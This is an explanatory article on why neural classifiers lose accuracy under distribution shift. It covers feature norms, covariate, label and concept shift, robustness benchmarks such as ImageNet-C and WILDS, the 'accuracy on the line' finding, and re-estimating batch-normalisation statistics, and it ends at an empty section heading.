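# Distribution Shift in Neural Classifiers and the Feature-Norm Explanation of Lost Accuracy

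## Classifiers, feature vectors and kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers fit it to examples that people have labelled and then run it on new inputs. Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Learning theory's usual guarantees that a classifier's error on a large training set is close to its error on new data depend on both sets coming from the same distribution. Under shift, those guarantees no longer apply, and classifiers often lose accuracy.

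There is more than one explanation for why classifiers lose accuracy under distribution shift. In *Larger Norm More Transferable*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) attributed the loss to short, uninformative feature vectors, the lists of numbers from which a network computes its class scores. Judging that explanation requires knowing how a vector's length, or norm, affects a prediction and what else can go wrong when the data shift.

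### From image to class probabilities

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses receives a picture of a dog as a grid of pixel values. A stack of layers, called the feature extractor, turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the feature vector f. In the networks that Xu and colleagues study, the extractor is a general image network such as ResNet (a widely used convolutional design) with some task-specific layers on top.

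The last linear layer, or head, has a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ (a single number) for each class k. It multiplies f and wₖ entry by entry, sums the products and adds the bias. The result is the logit of class k, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax then exponentiates the three logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all three, which gives three positive numbers that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number.

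A sum of products of this kind is an inner product, so elementary geometry gives a second way to write the logit:

logit of class k = |wₖ| |f| cos θₖ + bₖ

The bars stand for Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and θₖ is the angle between f and wₖ.

Training sets the weight length |wₖ| and the bias bₖ for each class, and afterwards they are the same for every picture. A class with a long weight vector or a large bias has an advantage over the others. *SphereReID* (2018), a paper on recognising the same person in different images, points out that when two classes are at the same angle to the feature vector, the classifier tends to choose the one with the longer weight vector.

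The other two quantities depend on the picture. The cosine measures how closely the direction of f matches the direction of class k. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each picture has one cosine per class but only one feature norm |f|, which multiplies all of those cosines.

Suppose, for example, that all three weight vectors have length 1, all biases are 0, and the dog picture's feature vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the dog weight vector, 0.5 with the cat vector and −0.2 with the horse vector. With a feature norm of 10, the logits are 9, 5 and −2, and the softmax gives dog a probability of about 98%. If the feature vector shrinks to length 1 without changing direction, the logits become 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2. Dog still ranks first, but its probability falls to about 50%.

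So when the biases are equal, the feature vector's length cannot change which class wins, only by how much. With unequal biases, it can. If cat has a bias of 0.5, the long vector still yields dog (9 against 5.5), but the short one yields cat (1.0 against 0.9), because the bias exceeds the lead of 0.4 that dog gets from the picture. *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification* (2021) describes a design that avoids this by fixing all biases at 0, all weight lengths at 1 and all feature norms at one shared value. That value then acts only as a temperature, which sets how concentrated the probabilities are.

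Ordinary training tends to lengthen features. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) proves that, for a correctly classified example with all directions held constant, the training loss falls steadily as the feature norm grows. In the dog example, the loss falls from about 0.69 at length 1 to about 0.02 at length 10. For a picture whose direction favours the wrong class, extra length hurts because it makes the network more confident in its mistake.

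A feature vector's length and direction are separate in the formula, but a network computes both from the same pixels, and a shift may well change both. *Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that in convolutional networks the norm tracks variation within a class while the angle tracks differences in meaning. If that is roughly right, short features could accompany errors caused by a change in direction. Finding short features and low accuracy together would therefore not show whether the change in length or the change in direction caused the errors.

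### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(x, y) for the joint probability of an input x and a label y. It factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is how common each class is, P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, based a set of definitions on these factors, partly because covariate shift had been defined inconsistently. Some papers defined it as a case where P(y | x) stays the same, and at least one as a case where P(y | x) changes.

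Covariate shift now usually means that P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The inputs look different, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat".

Label shift means that P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it starts flagging 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as it did in the training data. If the true rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray by about 53, so a finding that meant a 2% chance of pneumonia at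 the old rate means roughly a 52% chance at the new one. A detector with the old base rate built in will therefore miss cases, and Lipton and his co-authors suspect that the real rate in their example is above the 5% the detector reports.

Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the same picture of a bottle can need a different label in a different state. Unlabelled data may not reveal such a shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the pictures would look the same as before, and no method could detect the swap without new labels.

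The three definitions are idealisations and can overlap. Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the pneumonia example shows, but only because the base rate changes; the definition of pneumonia stays the same. Where each input has exactly one correct label, a change in class frequencies can satisfy the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. Both factors of a factorisation can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such combined shifts rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time.

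All of this assumes that the input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. An input that does not, such as a picture of a rabbit, is a novel-class input. The animal network cannot classify the rabbit correctly because its softmax divides 100% among cat, dog and horse. Lipton and colleagues explicitly exclude novel-class inputs by requiring every class in the target data to occur in the training data.

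The network should still answer "dog" when shown a cartoon dog, but it should decline to answer when shown a rabbit. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) treats the rabbit case as a yes-or-no decision between known and unknown images. The literature uses the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both cases, which is a problem for anyone studying feature norms because a norm that separates rabbits from dogs may not separate correctly classified cartoons from misclassified ones.

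### Training in one domain for use in another

The source domain is the distribution that the labelled training data came from, and the target domain is the distribution on which the classifier has to work. The simplest approach is a source-only model, which is trained on the source and applied unchanged to the target. Its target accuracy is the baseline for judging other methods.

Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses a collection of unlabeled target inputs. This situation is common because inputs are easier to collect than labels. A company with a spam filter trained on its existing users' mail can see a new user's mail long before that user has marked any of it as spam. In the standard version, the two domains share the same classes, so there are no novel-class inputs. Xu and colleagues also consider a "partial" version, in which the source has extra classes that never occur in the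 target.

Whether unlabelled target data can help depends on how the domains relate. The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider classifiers with two possible outputs, drawn from some class H (all linear classifiers, say), and prove that every classifier in H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(S, T) + λ

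The quantity d(S, T) is a divergence between the two input distributions, defined relative to H. For each pair of classifiers in H, the region of inputs on which they disagree has some probability under the source and some probability under the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs. The definition doesn't use labels, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence, though this adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

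The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach, and h* is the classifier that reaches it. The bound holds because the target error of a classifier h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement rate on the source is in turn at most the sum of their source errors. Since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ, these inequalities together bound the target error of h by its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ.

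If λ is large, no classifier in H performs well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good target classifier. They regard a small λ as the relevant case for adaptation, and in that case the first two terms mainly determine the bound.

### Why researchers aligned features

A developer can reduce the first term directly with labelled source data. They can also reduce the second term, even though the target pictures are fixed, because a neural network learns its own representation. The developer can apply the bound to feature vectors instead of pixels and train the extractor so that source and target features have nearly the same distribution. This approach, called distribution alignment, was the leading idea in the field for years.

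A popular version trains two networks against each other. Ben-David and colleagues had shown that one can estimate a divergence of this type by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Lower accuracy indicates closer domains. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) uses this estimate as a training signal. A discriminator learns to identify the domain from the feature vectors, while the extractor learns to produce features that make the discriminator fail but still support correct labels on the source. Other methods use no discriminator and instead match statistics of the two sets of features, such as their means and covariances.

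Alignment often helps. Xu and colleagues report that on Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, DANN raises average target accuracy from 46.1% for the source-only model to 57.6%. On VisDA2017, which goes from synthetic renderings to real images, the average gain is smaller, from 52.4% to 57.4%, and accuracy on one class, plants, drops from 81.0% to 51.9%.

### Why a small divergence is not enough

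Developers cannot measure λ without target labels, so alignment methods mostly treat it as a small constant. This is a problem because λ changes when the features change.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on the number line. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 only between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both domains, so λ is 0. If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But the source label is now 1 above ½, and the target label is 1 below ½. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so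 its two errors always add up to 1, and a classifier with no error on the source gets every target input wrong.

The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but it is no longer informative. The original problem was a covariate shift, in which one rule labelled both domains correctly. The extractor turned it into a concept shift among the features.

A second problem arises when class frequencies differ between domains. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any head will predict each class equally often in both, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose half the source inputs are positive and 80% of the target inputs are. A classifier that predicts "positive" equally often in both domains must have error rates in the two domains that sum to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. They also ran DANN on four transfers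 between sets of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose for roughly the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, but the digit sets also differ in style, so the experiment does not show that class frequencies alone caused it.

There is some evidence that λ grows in real networks too. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the lowest joint error is much higher on DANN's features than on an off-the-shelf ResNet-50's. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which aligning the features limits target accuracy to 20%, although source-only training would have transferred to the target.

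A large divergence does not mean that a classifier will fail, since the bound only sets an upper limit on its error. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) note that many models do well on targets far from their training data, and they ask when this should be possible. In their illustration, each input has two coordinates, the first of which gives the right label in both domains, and the target may lie where the source has no data. If the second coordinate predicts badly on the source, source data alone show which one to use. If both predict well on the source but only the first places target points near source points, unlabelled target data are enough to choose between them. If both also place target points near source points, the choice requires target labels.

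## How much accuracy classifiers lose on shifted data

Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how badly a classifier can do in a target domain, but its actual accuracy there has to be measured. Researchers usually take classifiers trained on a well-known data set, build a second test set that deliberately differs from the original in some way, and compare accuracy on the two. Many start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because so many published networks were trained on it. In every image test below, the right answer is one of the trained classes, so none of the lost accuracy comes from novel-class inputs.

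### A second ImageNet test set

The mildest shift appears when researchers repeat the original data collection as faithfully as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and kept to images from a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidate images for a class, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share of them who picked it is its selection frequency. For the new set, ImageNetV2, the researchers sampled ten images for each ImageNet class to match the selection frequencies of the original images.

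Every network tested did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a test of 10,000 images is about one point either way.

Another possible cause was overfitting to the old test images, which researchers had used to tune their networks for almost a decade. Overfitting should have made the later, more heavily tuned networks gain less accuracy on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more, about 1.1 points on the new set for each point on the old. This comparison would not detect overfitting that lowered every network's accuracy equally, but Recht and colleagues think a difference between the two sets of images is more likely.

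They also drew two further test sets from the same pool of candidates, again with correct labels. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy rose 2.1 points above its level on the original test set. Across all their test sets, accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labeled images they kept. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later reanalysis that found statistical biases in the construction of ImageNetV2 and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for them. If that estimate is right, most of the reported loss comes from selecting harder images.

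### Corrupted copies of the same images

Reusing the original images avoids the selection problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. The objects, labels and class frequencies are unchanged, so this is close to a pure covariate shift as long as the corruption doesn't hide the object.

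Some corruptions are much harder than others, and the benchmark corrects for this by comparing each network with AlexNet:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average score over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means that ResNet-50 makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it makes 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50 keeps almost all of this advantage under changes of brightness, where it scores 57, but loses most of it under frosted-glass blur, where it scores 89.

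Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version of the score, which subtracts each network's clean error to measure only the error added by corruption. By that measure, networks improved little from AlexNet to ResNet and may have become slightly worse. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images. Both scores pool the severities and divide by AlexNet's result, so they are good for ranking networks but do not give the accuracy to expect in, say, moderate fog.

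### Drawings, sketches and unusual viewpoints

ImageNet's creators told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps only the classes from ImageNet. It contains 30,000 cartoons, paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 of them, mostly from Flickr. Online workers filtered the search results, and graduate students checked them again. The researchers chose classes with plenty of renditions and left out near-identical ones, such as similar breeds of terrier, so a classifier's mistakes usually confuse clearly different classes.

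The table gives error rates, in per cent, on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes and on the renditions.

| Network | Photographs | Renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
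| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny worst-case changes to its input, gives the smallest gap in the table but also the worst error on renditions. It narrows the gap by making the network worse on photographs, so the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness. DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of distorting training images, together cut the error on renditions by more than ten points with almost no increase in error on photographs.

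*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a narrower test of the same kind. It matches ImageNet's validation set in classes and scale but consists of sketch-like images. Wang and colleagues wanted to test networks that rely on an object's overall structure, because ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on texture.

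*ObjectNet* tests networks on photographs of objects in unfamiliar positions. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. This breaks the usual link between an object and its background, which networks can exploit as a cue. After checking, 50,000 images in 313 classes remained. ImageNet networks are tested only on the 113 classes that ImageNet also includes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 and found a 40–45% drop in performance.

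The objects in ObjectNet are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make them easier to recognise. Further training on some ObjectNet images helped only a little, and Barbu and colleagues conclude that the random poses and settings make the dataset hard. That is plausible, but phone pictures taken on request also differ from pictures that people chose to share on Flickr, and a small percentage of the poses are difficult for humans too.

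### Hospitals, camera traps and reviewers

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each application to assemble ten data sets around shifts that occur when classifiers are deployed. The basic design is to train a classifier on some sites, test it on others, and compare the results with its accuracy on new examples from the training sites.

In the hospital data set, a classifier predicts whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contain tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so class frequencies cannot explain a loss of accuracy. The likely cause is differences in how hospitals stain their slides. In the camera-trap data set, a new camera brings a new angle, vegetation and lighting, and also a different mix of the 182 species, so covariate shift and label shift occur together.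 Koh and colleagues score classifiers on this data set with an average that gives rare species the same weight as common ones. In the Amazon data set, a classifier predicts star ratings from the text of reviews by people who do not appear in the training data. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, because the average over all reviewers could be high even if the classifier did badly on many of them.

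On all ten data sets, standard training gave substantially lower scores under shift than without it. Accuracy under shift can also vary widely by region. A network trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards recognised land use with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which had far fewer training images.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only data sets on which performance fell. They list others with equally real shifts but no appreciable loss, such as object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and sentiment classification across Yelp users. WILDS is therefore good evidence that everyday shifts can substantially reduce accuracy, but not of how often they do.

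Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in North America, then varied the camera, year and country one at a time. Pictures from an older camera or an earlier year made little difference to the error rate, but pictures from France roughly doubled it.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that on many shifts, networks with the same source accuracy also have almost the same accuracy on the shifted data, though in theory they could differ widely.

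They trained a large and varied set of models on the same source data, measured each model's accuracy on a source test set and a target test set, and plotted one point per model. Before fitting a line they applied the probit transform to both accuracies. The probit is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where raw accuracies bunch up because they can go no higher. The fitted relation is

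probit(target accuracy) = a × probit(source accuracy) + b

and the fit is remarkably good. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in transformed target accuracy (an R² of 0.996). The figure is 99.7% for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested on a re-collected version of it. It is 99.0% for fog on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for the satellite images. Target accuracy is lower than source accuracy throughout, but source accuracy predicts by how much.

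Training for longer, adding source data or changing a network's size moved models along the line but not off it. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks. These simple methods don't learn feature vectors, so short features cannot explain their lost accuracy. Two different mechanisms could still reduce accuracy by the same amount in the two kinds of model, but a property of the data that affects both would be a simpler explanation.

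Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

The probit removes the outer Φ and leaves a quantity that rises linearly with s. This holds for both test sets, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. Harder images (a larger m in the target) lower the line, and a different spread of difficulty changes its slope. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its main assumption is that the same images are hard for all models.

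### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues built a second model that also predicts when the pattern should fail. There are two classes, and each is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ and centres at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has source accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|). The shift multiplies the centres by α, multiplies the standard deviation by γ and pushes the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

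probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it. The last term therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√d, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

The argument holds only if the clouds are round. If they are elongated and the shift adds equal noise in all directions, two classifiers with the same source accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy. The one that relies more on directions in which the original data hardly vary loses more, because the noise in those directions is large compared with the original variation. Noise with the same shape as the data would hurt both equally. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found an R² of only 0.44 with equal noise in all directions, but 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

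Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived a linear relation between source and target error for another simple case, regression on fixed random features. The relation is exact when the model has more parameters than it needs and no explicit regularisation, and it clearly fails when the model has too few parameters. Neither theoretical result covers the trained networks in the experiments.

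The most worrying exception is the hospital data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so a hospital could hardly use source accuracy to choose among them. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. One suspected cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than patches. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by testing on many altered copies of a few images, the spread grew there too.

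### Effective robustness

The line makes it possible to separate two reasons for a good target score. A model may simply be better at the task, or it may lose less than other models of its quality. Effective robustness measures the second:

effective robustness = target accuracy − the target accuracy that the line predicts from the model's source accuracy

The line is fitted to models trained only on source data. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the untransformed accuracies and obtained target = 1.11 × source − 20.2, in per cent. For ResNet-152, with a source accuracy of 78.3%, this formula predicts a target accuracy of 66.7%, and the measured value was 67.0%. The network lost 11.3 points on the new images, but its effective robustness was close to zero because any model with its source accuracy would be expected to lose about that much. A model with 80% source accuracy and 71%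 target accuracy would be 2.4 points above the line.

Effective robustness is sometimes positive. The ResNet-50 trained with both kinds of distorted images has almost the same source accuracy as the plain one and is 10.7 points more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R. But similar methods hardly helped with the French shopfronts. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that improved robustness consistently across their tests, so an effective-robustness figure only makes sense for a named shift. The figure also depends on which models define the line, and it means very little where the line fits badly, as with the hospitals.

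### Pretraining and test data the model has already seen

All of these image results come from models published between 2012 and 2021, so they don't describe the current state of the art. The 63.9% error on renditions, for example, is not a good estimate for a model released in 2026. The results are still useful for showing what to check when a newer model does well. Newer models are often pretrained on far larger and more varied collections, so a high score may mean that the model is robust or only that its training data included images like those in the test.

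Pretraining alone did not reliably move models off the line. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the source data for the task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate in both domains but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet includes objects seen from more angles than a set of fixed cameras captures, and that this variety helps with a new camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

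Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, which was possible because CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet. On the re-collected images, these networks lost less accuracy than the usual line predicts. Since they had not been trained on CIFAR-10, this suggests that part of the ordinary loss comes from fitting peculiarities of the original images. The networks still did somewhat worse on the new images, so part of the loss seems to come from the new images being harder. CLIP, a model that can classify images from written descriptions of the classes, was only slightly above the usual line. Miller and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on.

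A model can be familiar with a test in two ways. The first is by having trained on the same images. Barbu and colleagues mention that a popular data set of bird photographs turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that anyone can search a training set for copies. They require testers to remove the border before use, and they forbid training on the images.

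The second way is harder to guard against because it needs no duplicates. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and it could do better on renditions. But Instagram is full of drawings and paintings, which ImageNet excludes, so a rendition such as a cartoon of a dog was hardly a shift for this network. The researchers did not count this as a success for pretraining in general, since pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet had lowered the error by only 1.1 points.

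The Gaussian model leads to the same conclusion. Its line depends on the classifier being independent of the direction of the shift, so pretraining data that contain information about that direction can put a model above the line. Such a model works well for a user who needs cartoons recognised, but its accuracy on them is weak evidence that it will stay accurate under the next unfamiliar shift. If a current model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include many drawings, odd viewpoints and Flickr photographs, so its scores on these benchmarks are hard to interpret without knowing what those data contained.

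### Tables with missing columns

Shifts also affect classifiers that work on tables, with one row per case and one column per measurement. Once such a classifier is in use, a sensor may break or a clinic may stop recording a value. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models on twelve tables and then removed columns at test time. They filled each gap with the column's training average, or with its most common value if the column held categories.

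Cheng and colleagues call this a feature shift, to distinguish it from a change in the values of a fixed set of columns. Once the missing values are filled in, it is also a distribution shift in the broad sense. It is not a pure covariate shift, because patients whose missing blood pressure was filled in with the average do not have the same risk of disease as patients whose pressure really was average.

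On the tables with two classes, XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, lost 7.6% of its original accuracy when 20% of the columns were removed and 21.8% when 40% were removed. TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, lost 2.2% and 4.2%. When every column is replaced, all rows are identical. A model given only those rows must predict the same class for each, so its accuracy equals the frequency of that class.

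A small loss again does not mean that a model performs well. A neural model called NODE lost only 0.9% with 20% of the columns missing, but it ranked 22nd of 24 on the intact tables and 23rd on the damaged ones. Cheng and colleagues report that models with better scores on intact tables also tend to do better on damaged ones. This resembles accuracy on the line, but the relation is much looser than on ImageNetV2, where the order of the networks hardly changed. In the two-class tasks, ModernNCA ranked first on intact tables but fell to 22nd when 20% of the columns were missing and to last at 40%.

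Performance drops most when the removed columns are closely related to the target. Cheng and colleagues added up the correlations between the removed columns and the target, and found that the sum had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss in performance. Missing information explains only part of this loss, because models trained on the reduced tables from the start did better than models that were trained on all the columns and then lost some of them.

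## Changes in input statistics, class frequencies and labelling rules

A benchmark score measures how much accuracy a classifier loses, but not which step of its computation caused the loss. Researchers can identify the cause by repairing only one step and measuring how much accuracy comes back. This works when a network normalises its activations with outdated statistics, and when its probabilities reflect outdated class frequencies. If the labelling rule has changed, a repair needs new labels or an assumption about how the rule changed.

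### Stored means and variances that no longer fit

Most convolutional image networks, including the standard ResNet-50, contain many batch normalisation layers. These layers speed up training by keeping activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, on a common scale. Activations come in channels, each holding the outputs of one filter at every position in the image. For each channel, the layer turns an activation x into

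y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses the stored averages for every input, so that the prediction for one picture does not depend on which other pictures arrive with it.

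The stored values fit only as long as the activations keep the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The next step is often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. On clean images, about half of the normalised activations are positive and pass through it. Now suppose fog lowers the channel's mean to 0.8 and its standard deviation to 0.4. An activation of 1.2 is one standard deviation above the mean for foggy images, but the layer normalises it to −0.8 and the ReLU replaces it with 0. If the activations follow a normal distribution, only about one in 700 still passes through. With the mean and standard deviation of the foggy images, the layer would have normalised 1.2 to 1, the same value it gives an activation one standard deviation above the mean on clean images.

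Every later layer then receives misplaced inputs. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed this in a small ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Many activations moved outside their training range, and recomputing the statistics on each test batch brought them back. In the fog example, the channel's output also drops almost to zero, so a similar mismatch near the end of a network could shorten the feature vector, which would make the short features a symptom of the outdated statistics.

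### What re-estimated statistics recover

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, kept a network's weights and replaced only the stored means and variances with values computed on the corrupted images, which requires no labels. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and its mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. All 25 networks in a widely used software library improved, typically by around 10 points of corruption error. A concurrent paper, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), reports the same effect and traces the technique to earlier research on domain adaptation.

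If only a few target images are available, their mean and variance are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix them with the stored values:

mean used = N/(N + n) × source mean + n/(N + n) × target mean

The variance follows the same formula, where n is the number of target images and N acts as a number of imaginary source images. With N = 0, the repaired network needed about eight images to beat the unrepaired one, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With a suitable N, a single image lowered the mean corruption error to 71.4.

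The benefit depends heavily on the type of shift. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates, in per cent, as Schneider and colleagues measured them.

| Test images | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 60.8 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled together | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions) | 78.2 | 76.0 |

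Re-estimating the mean and variance helps when all the target images share the same change, such as fog. When each image has a different corruption, one mean and one variance cannot fit them all. Re-estimation gave no gain on ImageNetV2. The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 classifies no better than chance. Nado and colleagues also found weaker results on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions.

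Schneider and colleagues conclude that differences in means and variances can explain most of the accuracy lost to corruption, but their figures suggest a smaller share. ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% on clean images, so corruption raises it by about 37 points, and re-estimation recovers 11.5 of them, or just under a third. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable because the corruption has destroyed detail in the image. They also report that the distance between source and target statistics correlates with the error rate. But the correlation persists after re-estimation, so the distance may partly reflect how severe the corruption is.

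Networks without batch normalisation also lose accuracy. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, had a mean corruption error of 72.4. This is lower than the error of the ordinary network with stored statistics, but higher than that network's error with re-estimated statistics. Schneider and colleagues infer that networks without batch normalisation have a similar mismatch, but that it is spread through their weights and is therefore harder to correct. Re-estimation brought no real benefit to networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. It changed the mean corruption error of one from 51.7 to 51.6 and raised that of a larger one from 45.7 to 47.3.

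The mismatch can also arise during domain adaptation. Many methods mix source and target images in the same training batch, so each layer normalises both with the same mean and variance. *Transferable Normalization* (Wang, Jin et al., 2019) computes these statistics separately for each domain and reports higher target accuracy for several adaptation methods, including DANN. It also gives more weight to channels whose statistics differ little between domains, so the gain does not come from separate statistics alone.

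### Batches that misrepresent the target

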